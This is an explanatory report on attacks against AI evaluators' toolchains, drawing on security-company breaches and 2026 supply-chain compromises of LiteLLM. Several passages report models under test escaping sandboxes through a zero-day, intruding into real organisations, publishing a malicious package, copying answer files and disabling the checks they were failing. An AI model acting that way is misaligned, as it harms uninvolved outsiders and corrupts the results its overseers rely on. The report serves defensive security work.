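# Protecting AI Evaluators, Red Teams and Safety Researchers from Attacks on Their Own Tools

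## What is an AI evaluator's toolchain, and who might attack it?

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Evaluators may work inside or outside the company that built the model. A red team is a group that tests a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, and many evaluators also do some red teaming. All of them rely on a toolchain, which is the software, services, data, accounts and machines they need to run a test and read its results. Someone who gets into a toolchain may be able to steal what the evaluator holds or change what the evaluator reports. The model under test can also cause a compromise, as became clear in 2026.

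The big AI companies have their own testing teams. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and argues that commercial pressure can leave such teams with blind spots. Governments have also set up testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. METR, a non-profit, used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one risk study, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Commercial testers include Irregular, which builds security tests and runs them on a platform that several leading AI companies use.

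### One test from start to finish

Evaluators usually test whether an unreleased model can break into a computer by giving it a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Harder versions take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network.

According to its guide, testers install *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for testing language models, from PyPI, a package registry from which people download software. They use another command to install the package that connects to the chosen AI company. Each package has dependencies, which are other pieces of software it needs to run, and those have dependencies of their own. Build pipelines are the automated systems that test, assemble and publish this software. Before the test begins, the tester is therefore already trusting the registry, the pipelines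 and many strangers. Because an installed package normally runs with her own permissions, it puts at risk any credentials on her machine, such as passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system.

This allows a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines the term more narrowly, as an attacker breaking into a software vendor's network and altering the product before it goes out to customers. Evaluators need the broader definition because much of what they install comes from volunteers who have no vendor's network to break into, and some of their suppliers are contractors who provide a test environment.

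Next the tester needs access to the model. Following Inspect's basic instructions, she puts an API key, a string that identifies her account to the AI company's servers, in the settings of the session where the test will run. She needs a key for each company whose models she tests. A thief who copies a key can use the models it gives access to at someone else's expense, including any that are unreleased.

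Larger evaluators try to keep such keys out of individual tests. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes a relay that receives requests for models, checks that the person asking has permission, and forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider. The process running the test holds only a short-lived token. This limits what any one test can leak, but it makes the relay a very valuable target.

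Once access is arranged, the evaluator runs the test with an evaluation harness, such as Inspect, which is software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records what it does. The harness sends the model the task, the model replies with a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. This repeats until the model produces the flag or runs out of turns. A short example in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation gives the model a command line, a to-do list and three attempts.

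Those commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code or model inside it from affecting anything outside. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which both the model and the harness stay outside, and only the model's commands run inside. The institute foresees that an agent could use the sandbox to attack the harness that controls it.

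METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explicitly treats the process that runs the harness as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The sandbox holds no model key or relay address, and it has no internet connection unless somebody grants it outbound access, meaning permission to connect to other systems. The trusted process has open outbound access because it must download packages and call the relay. A malicious package installed in that process would therefore run with trusted status, beside a working token and with internet access, and the sandbox would not stop it.

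Many evaluators now share this harness. METR's *Inspect Hawk* explains that METR's platform runs on Inspect, and Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* announced that Apollo would build all its new tests on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends shared frameworks because they reduce home-made errors and make results easier to reproduce. This is probably good advice for the quality of the science, but sharing a framework also means that one bad release of one package could reach a good part of the field at once.

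The next component is the scorer, the program or model that decides whether the model being tested completed the task. Irregular counts a run as a success when the flag, an unguessable string, appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or its answers. This removes human judgement from the score but doesn't show how the model obtained the string. A simple text check like this needs no credential, but a scorer that is itself a language model needs its own model access, so there may be another key or token to protect. The correct answers are also secrets, and METR advises keeping them in a container with no network connection.

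The last part of the toolchain is the transcript, the record of the model's reasoning, actions and tool outputs during one run. Reviewers read transcripts to find broken tasks, cheating and behaviour that the score doesn't show. They cannot read everything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's July 2026 review of its security tests had 141,006 runs to cover. Software therefore does much of the scanning, often using a language model, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check such scanners against human labels. The evaluator trusts that the record is complete and that nobody has edited it. The credentials at this step are the reviewers' logins to the transcript store and any passwords that the model came across and the harness recorded. METR's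 *Security* describes one precaution, tying permission to read a result to permission to use the model that produced it.

### Why evaluators are worth attacking

Unreleased models are an obvious target for attackers. Evaluators test models before release to find out what they can do, so a small outside organisation may have access that no customer can buy. This access ranges from sending the model questions to inspecting its internal workings. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR staff use animal codenames for unreleased models even among themselves, and only the researchers on a given evaluation may see the model's output.

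Evaluators also often use models that are more dangerous than the public versions. Security tests commonly run with reduced safeguards, which means the company switches off filters used in the public product so that testers can measure what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute, as a trusted partner, can disable the filters that block dangerous cyber behaviour. A criminal with a key to such a model would not have to defeat those filters.

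Evaluators' notes are also sensitive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system the institute had tested. Until companies fix these vulnerabilities, the unpublished details amount to instructions for bypassing the safeguards. METR (2026) places information about model designs, training processes, release dates and companies' internal incidents in its most sensitive class. Because evaluators compare models, one organisation may also hold keys to the services of several competing companies.

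Test results are also a possible target. The UK AI Security Institute supports AI companies' safety decisions, and companies use test results to choose safeguards before release. Someone who can alter a result could, in principle, help a dangerous model get released or delay a rival's model.

METR's own disclosures are some of the best public evidence of actual attacks on evaluators. In March 2026, a thief took a METR key for public models from a researcher's personal cloud machine, where a software fault had switched off the login check. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because evaluators' normal work, like theft, can produce huge volumes of requests and streams of odd errors. In May, attackers ran a sustained campaign against METR's public systems and staff. They appeared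 to want money and may have been after access to frontier models. METR believes that neither episode exposed sensitive information, although a database reachable through a flaw in one of its public services did contain some sensitive model output by mistake.

These cases suggest that people will attack evaluators for model access and computing credit. They don't show anyone trying to change a test result, so for now the argument for that motive is based on incentives. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, acknowledge that some of the threats they map are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

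### Three sources of compromise

An invented evaluator will help here. Larkfield is a non-profit with twelve staff and keys to five companies' models.

Some attackers target a specific person or organization. A group that wants an unreleased model might read Larkfield's website, find the engineer who runs its tests, and write to her pretending to be from a conference where she spoke last year. Such attackers have a clear goal and can keep trying, as those who targeted METR did in May.

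Other malware (software written to do harm) hits whoever installs it. A thief hides password-stealing code in a popular charting library, and Larkfield installs the update on the same morning as several thousand shops, banks and students. The thief, who has never heard of Larkfield, may find out what its keys give access to when he sorts through what he stole, or he may sell them without checking. The March theft from METR was similarly indiscriminate, though it involved no malicious package. METR suspects that the thief was searching newly registered websites for any exposed AI keys.

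The remaining source is the model under test, when it takes an unintended route to its goal. Larkfield asks a model to break into a practice server. The server is misconfigured and the task can't be done, so the model searches the network, finds the machine that holds the answers and copies the flag. No outside attacker is involved, and the model need not have any purpose beyond the task. Real cases have gone further. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker when first exploited, to leave a test environment, and had entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within weeks Anthropic reported intrusions into three organisations during tests in Irregular's environment, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests.

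Hurel and colleagues divide the field a little differently, into deliberate exploitation by people, unintentional compromise, and model misbehaviour. Their middle category covers mistakes such as a folder left open to the public. Such a mistake is perhaps better understood as a weakness that any of the three sources can use. A failed login check gave a thief access at METR, and a misunderstanding about internet access let a model out in the Irregular tests. The sources can also overlap. One of the models in Anthropic's report became a supply-chain attacker when it published a malicious package on PyPI.

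### Three kinds of harm

The theft of secrets is the most familiar harm. In a hypothetical case, someone copies Larkfield's key to an unreleased model and sells the key, and for two weeks strangers use the model with its filters off. Replacing the key ends their access but can't recover anything they have already taken.

False results are harder to see. Suppose a tampered scorer at Larkfield records failure on forty tasks that the model completed. The company concludes from the report that the model is a poor hacker and ships it with light safeguards. There is no missing data or unexpected bill to alert anyone to the tampering. The opposite error is just as possible, since a model that finds the answer file will look more capable than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the common faults of evaluations, along with models that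 search for answers online or disable the checks they are failing.

An evaluation can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. For example, Larkfield might give the fictional target of an exercise a name that turns out to belong to a real clinic. If the sandbox has an internet connection that nobody checked, the model could break into the real clinic's booking system. The clinic would have no reason to suspect an AI test and might never learn of it unless Larkfield told them. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations affected by its tests, neither had detected the intrusion.

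## What happened when attackers breached security companies and build pipelines?

AI evaluators have published only a few accounts of attacks on themselves, but security companies and software suppliers have published theirs for more than a decade. Like evaluators, these companies hold other organisations' secrets and supply software that many customers install without inspecting it. Attackers took advantage of both traits in six well-documented breaches between 2011 and 2025.

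### Stealing what a security company knows

In 2011 RSA was the main supplier of two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity to log in. Its SecurID devices displayed a regularly changing number that employees typed in when they logged in. According to Dark Reading, RSA had more than 70% of the market and had shipped about 25 million devices.

In 2011, attackers broke into RSA's systems and took information about SecurID, its two-factor authentication product. In an open letter that March, RSA told customers it was confident that nobody could use the information to attack them directly, but that the information could make two-factor authentication less effective as part of a broader attack (quoted in Schneier's *RSA Security, Inc Hacked*). Anyone who wanted to break into a company protected by SecurID therefore had a reason to attack RSA first. RSA's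 executives later blamed two groups working together, most likely with a government's money, according to eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011).

RSA's customers also had trouble finding out how much danger they were in. In *Breach of Trust*, Carr (2011) reviewed five statements RSA issued between March and June. He found them poor on the most important points: what the attackers had taken, how much of it, and which customers it affected.

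An AI evaluator that holds notes on how to get past a model's safeguards is in a similar position to RSA. A thief could use the notes against the AI company's product without breaking into the company's network. The company would need to know which notes the thief had so that it could fix those weaknesses first. The evaluator could tell the company this only if it had kept track of what it stored and where.

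FireEye, another security company, released much more information about its breach. Its red team had been testing customers' defences for over 15 years and had built a large collection of tools. On 8 December 2020, FireEye (2020) announced that state-sponsored attackers had stolen them. MSSP Alert's *State-Sponsored Hackers Steal FireEye Red Team Security Testing, Assessment Tools* reported that the company also disclosed the theft to investors that day in a filing with the US financial regulator. The tools ranged from simple scripts for gathering information about a network to frameworks for running an attack. Many were already public, and none contained a zero-day.

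FireEye didn't know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them, so it tried to make them less useful either way. With the announcement, it released hundreds of free detection rules in formats that common security programs could read. It also listed the known software flaws to fix to limit what the tools could do. FireEye had not seen anyone use the stolen tools, and CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert issued the same day, recorded no reports of misuse either. It was too early to tell whether the rules worked, but defenders had them before any known attack.

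An evaluator would find this response hard to copy. FireEye could publish its rules because they help a network's owner to recognise a tool. Publishing a stolen collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would give them to everybody, and usually only the company that runs the model can block them. The evaluator would have to warn each AI company privately. One advantage is that a company running a model on its own servers can fix a weakness for all its users at once, whereas FireEye depended on thousands of other organisations to install its rules. But the stolen material might also be more dangerous, because unfixed weaknesses in a model's safeguards are closer to zero-days than to the well-known methods in FireEye's tools.

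### Malicious code in trusted releases

FireEye detected the intruders in November 2020. It later told SolarWinds, which makes network management software, that someone had compromised its Orion product, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

SolarWinds concluded that the attackers had been inside its systems since at least the beginning of 2019. They did a test run that October, then put malicious code into the versions of Orion released between March and June 2020. They added the code while the build pipeline was assembling the program and left the stored source code unchanged, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it.

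SolarWinds then signed the finished updates as usual. A digital signature lets customers confirm who published a file and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The attackers had inserted their malicious code before SolarWinds signed the Orion updates, so customers who checked the signature correctly confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds and still installed the malicious code.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download. Others installed it on a server without internet access, where the malicious code could not contact the attackers. Of the servers with internet access, only a very small proportion showed any contact with the attackers' own server. SolarWinds, which has a reason to prefer a low number, estimated that proportion from a sample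 of records from the internet's address-lookup system.

The American authorities described the same pattern, however. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued jointly by several agencies, reported that about 18,000 customers were affected. It said the attackers went on to exploit far fewer, including fewer than ten US government agencies, to gather intelligence. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

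Installing the update exposed a customer, but the attackers followed up only where they saw something worth having. A small organisation with access to unreleased models could well be such a target. Blocking outbound access also protected some customers who had installed the malicious version. An evaluator whose harness runs with open outbound access, as METR's does, would not have had that protection.

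The maintainer of XZ Utils willingly gave an attacker control of the project, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had to break into a build pipeline. XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years as an unpaid hobby. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

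Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first change in October 2021, and useful contributions followed. In the spring of 2022, two other people, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone new. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest but his health had limited what he could do. Many of the email addresses used in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Tan more power.

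It worked, and by the end of June 2022 Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By December Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. Version 5.6.0, released almost a year later in February 2024, contained a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Collin, who writes as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Tan had created and signed both releases with the backdoor, so the signatures were genuine but were the attacker's own.

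The software developer Andres Freund found the backdoor after noticing slow remote logins on a test version of Debian, a popular kind of Linux. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that over several weeks the logins had used a lot of processing power and a tool for finding memory faults had given odd errors. In his measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ Utils, then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself.

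Freund published his warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release. Tan and others had been pressing Linux distributions to adopt the affected versions, but few had done so by then, and most of those only in pre-release editions. Nobody had been looking for a backdoor in XZ Utils, and Freund said he was not a security researcher.

Two CISA officials concluded that one volunteer should not bear the burden of security, and that companies should support the free software they use with money or developers' time, Cybersecurity Dive reported. AI evaluators also use this software, and the volunteers who maintain the packages they install can hand control to somebody else at any time. An attacker willing to do two years of useful work would be hard to tell from an ordinary contributor.

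### Credentials lost through a shared supplier

Codecov's service measures how much of a program's code its automated tests cover. In 2021, many customers' build pipelines downloaded a script from Codecov and ran it during each round of tests. Pipelines often need credentials to fetch private code or publish a finished program, and the script ran in the same environment as those credentials.

Codecov accidentally left one of its own credentials in a software package it distributed to the public. An attacker used the credential to alter Codecov's Bash Uploader script, which then sent the attacker the credentials from each pipeline where it ran. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), customers could have downloaded the altered script during 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April 2021.

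Codecov published a checksum for the script, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if anybody alters the file. One customer discovered the change to the script when the checksum of its own download didn't match the published one, and told Codecov. Apparently, nobody else had made the comparison and reported a problem in the previous two months. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) acknowledges that the company had always offered this check but had never properly documented it.

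Codecov disclosed the attack publicly on 15 April, and CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021) later urged every user to look for signs of it. The consequences for each customer depended on what its pipeline held. HashiCorp, which makes software for managing cloud systems, had exposed the key it used to sign its releases. A thief with that key could have made malicious software look like HashiCorp's own, though HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) reports no evidence that anyone did. The company still had to replace the key, re-sign its existing releases, and issue new versions of Terraform, its best-known program, because Terraform automatically checked downloads against the old key.

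The breach at Rapid7, a security company, is perhaps the most useful case for evaluators. Rapid7 (2021) had used the Codecov script on a single server, which tested and built internal tools for a service that monitors customers' networks, and had not used it on product code. An outsider still got into a small part of the company's internal code, which contained some credentials and data about security alerts at certain customers. Rapid7 found no changes to the code and no access to other systems.

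At Rapid7, the attackers found credentials and customers' data in internal tools. AI developers had a similar problem in 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models. Evaluators also write a lot of internal software, including tasks, scorers and scripts for running tests. They might reasonably treat it as less sensitive than a product because no customer installs it, but it could also hold credentials and private data.

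A supplier that plays no part in building software can also cause this kind of loss. Drift is a chat program that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection used a token that let Drift into the customer's account without a password.

The attackers started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They had access to it from March to June 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesloft (2025), summarising an outside investigation, reported that the whole intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September.

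Between 8 and 18 August the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues, who investigated for Google, judged in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the attackers mainly wanted to collect credentials. After each theft the attackers searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might get them into other systems.

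Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected, according to an August report by The Hacker News (2025). By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. The true number is probably somewhere in between. CRN's *Proofpoint, Tenable, CyberArk Impacted In Third-Party Salesforce Breach* listed ten security companies among those that had disclosed a loss, including Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Cloudflare.

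Cloudflare (2025), which protects websites and networks, published one of the most detailed accounts. On 17 August the attackers took the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in these messages, but people with a technical problem sometimes paste in a key or a log. The company searched the stolen text, found 104 working credentials for its own services and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

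Salesloft shut off the connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't hear that it was affected until 23 August, and it notified its own customers on 2 September. Salesloft first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August Larsen and colleagues warned that the attackers had taken tokens for other services too. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

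Okta, which sells login systems, also used Drift but kept the attackers out. It accepted Drift's tokens only from certain internet addresses, and the attackers were trying stolen tokens from other addresses. CyberScoop noted that many companies skip this precaution because it takes a lot of manual work and needs help from every supplier.

An evaluator could lose secrets in much the same way. Staff discussing a failed test with an AI company might paste a key or part of a transcript into a support message, a shared document or a chat. The evaluator's security would then depend partly on every supplier that can read that text, including suppliers that have nothing to do with testing AI.

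### How closely do AI evaluators resemble these companies?

Evaluators most resemble these companies in their privileged access. RSA's information and Drift's tokens were valuable mainly because they could help an attacker reach other organisations, and the same is true of an evaluator's keys. A relay such as METR's holds access to several AI companies in one place, as Drift held access to hundreds of customers' accounts.

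Evaluators also depend on trusted updates, usually as customers. The UK AI Security Institute is a supplier too, somewhat like SolarWinds, because it publishes Inspect. The SolarWinds attackers ignored most of the organisations they could have entered, but attackers might want to enter a much larger share of them in a field as small and specialised as AI evaluation.

These breaches are a good precedent for the theft of an evaluator's sensitive findings, but they give less support to the worry that someone will alter its results. None of the accounts of the six breaches describes an attacker changing a security company's findings about a customer. Rapid7 checked its internal code for unauthorised changes and found none. SolarWinds and XZ Utils show that attackers can change what trusted software does without anyone noticing for weeks or months, and someone would need that ability to tamper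 with a scorer. In both cases, however, the attackers used it to gain access to computers.

These companies were larger and had more money than most outside AI evaluators. SolarWinds had help from the security company CrowdStrike and the accountants KPMG. Cloudflare used staff from security, IT, legal, communications and other departments, and wrote its own software to search the stolen data. A non-profit as small as the invented Larkfield couldn't do this and might never learn how an intruder got in. The UK AI Security Institute is much better able to respond this way, but it isn't typical of outside evaluators.

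Still, money did not prevent these breaches, and some of the most effective precautions cost little. One customer caught the Codecov attack by comparing two strings. Small suppliers were often the weak point. XZ Utils had depended on one volunteer, and Codecov decided to build a dedicated security team only after its breach. A small evaluator has fewer accounts and machines to protect than Cloudflare, but it probably lacks the capacity to investigate a breach. This also limits the public evidence, because organisations that couldn't investigate, or chose to stay silent, are missing from it. About a month after the Codecov disclosure, The Record counted only four companies that had publicly admitted a loss through it.

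The biggest difference is that the model an evaluator is testing may itself carry out an attack. FireEye's tools did nothing until a person used them, but an evaluator may tell a capable model to break into a system and let it choose the method. Security companies have some experience with this, since their analysts run malicious software in isolated environments to see what it does. But most malicious software follows prewritten instructions, whereas a model can examine its environment and try something new when its first attempt fails.

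This also makes intruders harder to notice. Freund investigated a half-second delay and a few strange errors because they were unusual on his machine. They would look normal on a machine where a model is scanning networks, crashing programs and trying passwords as part of a test. This is partly why METR was slow to notice the theft of its key in March 2026.

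## How did compromised packages reach AI developers in 2026?

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, twice in 2026. In March they got in through the security scanner Trivy. In October they used a key that the company had accidentally exposed in May and never revoked. Between the two attacks, attackers in another campaign put malicious code into more than 170 packages, including one from the AI company Mistral.

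### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

AI companies expect requests to their models in different formats. LiteLLM lets a programmer write every request in OpenAI's format and translates it for more than 100 models. A developer can build it into a single program, or an organisation can run it as a gateway, a central server that passes on all its staff's requests, much as METR's relay does.

LiteLLM has to present a valid key to each AI company it contacts, so the machine it runs on often holds keys for several companies. Even an ordinary bug can expose these keys. Six days before the March attack, LiteLLM's incident reports recorded one that could copy them in plain text into logs that administrators could read.

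The package is also widely used. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, put its downloads at more than 95 million a month. The security company Wiz estimated that the package was in 36% of cloud environments, according to The Record's *Supply chain attack hits widely-used AI package, risks impacting thousands of companies*.

Many of these users never chose LiteLLM, because it was installed as a dependency of another tool. The security company SOCRadar (2026) names several AI tools that could install it this way, including MLflow, which records machine-learning experiments, and OpenHands, a coding agent. An evaluator could install either one without knowing that LiteLLM came with it.

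### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Developers often have their build pipelines run it on each new version of their code, which puts it in the same environment as the pipeline's credentials.

Attackers first stole credentials from the Trivy project in late February, according to Trend Micro, a security company. Aqua replaced only some of its credentials, and on 19 March the attackers attacked again. They substituted a malicious version of Trivy for the one that pipelines normally fetched, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes. The malicious version stole credentials from the pipelines that ran it. Akamai (2026) reported that the same thing happened a few days later to tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

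LiteLLM's pipeline ran a scanner called Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blamed three weaknesses in their own company's setup. The pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it used the compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps. Those credentials included long-lived ones for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, which a scanner never needs.

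On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. They did not change the project's main source code, so a user who read the code on GitHub before installing the package would have found nothing wrong, as with SolarWinds.

The malicious versions took cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. They also took keys to AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Installing the second version was enough to lose all this, even if no program ever used LiteLLM.

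Such attacks spread because some people who install a package also publish packages, and their machines may hold the tokens they publish with, according to PyPI's incident report (2026). An attacker who steals one of those tokens can put malicious code into the next package and collect more tokens from its users. Ben Read of Wiz called this a "snowball effect". Shortly after the LiteLLM attack, malicious versions of a package from the communications company Telnyx appeared on PyPI and stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traced both attacks to Trivy.

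Evaluators that publish software can become part of such a chain, because an attacker who steals a publishing token from one evaluator's machine could use it to get into many other machines.

### How one engineer found the March attack

An engineer at FutureSearch, which had tools that depended on LiteLLM, published a minute-by-minute account of the attack in *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). At 10:58, six minutes after the second malicious version was uploaded, an add-on in his code editor downloaded it. The add-on depended on LiteLLM and accepted the newest version, so the download happened without him asking for it.

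His laptop then became very slow, with about 11,000 processes running, and at 11:09 he forced it to shut down. A mistake in the attackers' code had made it start endless copies of itself, and without that mistake he might have noticed nothing.

The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find the cause. It first answered that the strange commands were normal for AI coding tools and that there was no malware. It suggested that a copy of Claude Code had got stuck in a loop. He kept asking, and at 11:40 the agent found the malicious file. At 11:58, working inside an isolated container, he confirmed that PyPI was still distributing it. He reported it to PyPI and published a warning at 12:02.

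The first answer was wrong, but it was a reasonable guess. Machines used for AI development run a lot of automated commands, many of which look odd, and malware can be mistaken for one of them.

The engineer had to assume attackers had stolen his server keys, his Google cloud login, several database passwords and every other secret in his settings files. One of his projects on the same laptop was unaffected because he had restricted it to older versions of LiteLLM.

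### How many organisations did the March attack affect?

Published figures for the attack's duration and download count differ by more than a factor of two. Dholakia and Jaff said that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reported 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI later reported that the versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times.

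PyPI's figures are probably right. PyPI runs the registry, and the FutureSearch engineer's account contradicts the shorter time, because he downloaded a fresh copy at 11:58, more than half an hour after the package had supposedly gone. PyPI also received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from the first malicious version, that was 11:58, the minute the engineer wrote to PyPI.

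Neither download count gives the number of victims. A pipeline can download the same package dozens of times a day, and some of those downloads go to temporary machines with few secrets. But a single download to a machine with important secrets could expose a whole company's cloud account.

PyPI estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were taking the latest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depend on LiteLLM would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. Not all users of these packages were exposed, since a user can record exact versions in a separate file and install only those. But anyone who installed one of these packages afresh that morning without such a file could have received the malware.

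In August, the security company CloudSEK said it had obtained about 434,000 files that it judged the attackers had captured in the campaign, and it linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warned that these totals "are not a victim count". Another company, Hudson Rock, found 433,909 files in an archive of stolen material. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, 118,829 of them were copies of data from pipeline machines, and the archive pointed to 2,488 business domains.

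Some coverage claimed more than this evidence supports. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that well-known companies, which it named, had lost credentials and that the attackers had compromised 434,000 pipelines. That figure appears to be the number of files, and Hudson Rock's count suggests that most of the files were not pipelines. Finding a company's domain in a stolen file also doesn't prove that the company lost credentials, because one of its suppliers could have written it there.

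Some people in the data may not have installed LiteLLM. SOCRadar reported that the August analysis dated the start of the exposure to before the malicious versions reached PyPI. Pipelines that had run the compromised Trivy in the preceding days could explain the earlier date, if some of the files came from them.

However, the data contained working credentials. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys and found them still valid nearly five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

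### The May campaign

On 11 May 2026, the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and of two packages on PyPI. Researchers named the campaign "Mini Shai-Hulud", after an earlier attack that spread from package to package. It hit packages from TanStack, which makes tools for building websites, and from Guardrails AI, which makes software that checks the output of language models.

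It also hit mistralai, Mistral AI's package for using its models from Python. Evaluators install packages like this to test a particular company's models. Someone who set up a test of a Mistral model that day and accepted the latest version could have run the malware in the trusted part of the toolchain, alongside the model keys.

LiteLLM was not affected this time because, its maintainers explained, it sends requests straight to Mistral's servers and doesn't use the mistralai package. Avoiding that dependency protected LiteLLM's users without anyone having to detect the attack.

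### The key that nobody revoked

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a settings file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's internal LiteLLM Agent Platform. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file from view and made a note to revoke its keys. Jensen and Wang (2026) acknowledge in the company's root-cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, that staff never revoked the master key.

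The Agent Platform was an experiment in having AI agents write code and propose changes to LiteLLM's repositories. The company had given it access to GitHub through a token from the organisation owner's account. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token allowed them to do almost anything. It also let anyone holding it skip the second login check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive actions.

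On 10 October, four and a half months after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. That night the attacker used the token to steal those of two engineers who could approve changes, then deleted the records of the runs used in the theft, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker also got into several other internal systems. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker mainly searched those systems for keys to AI models.

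Nobody at LiteLLM appears to have noticed for eleven days. At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI. A few minutes later the same version appeared as a container image, a ready-to-run copy that many organisations use for their gateways.

A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. in California), and PyPI froze the release at 13:23. The container images stayed up for another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The attack did not affect customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release.

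Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz identified this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts at the owners' expense.

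By then the malicious package had been gone from PyPI for more than two hours. Removing it stopped new infections but didn't help people whose keys had already been stolen, and those who waited until the next morning to replace their keys were probably too late. The thief who took METR's key misused it in much the same way but got in by another route.

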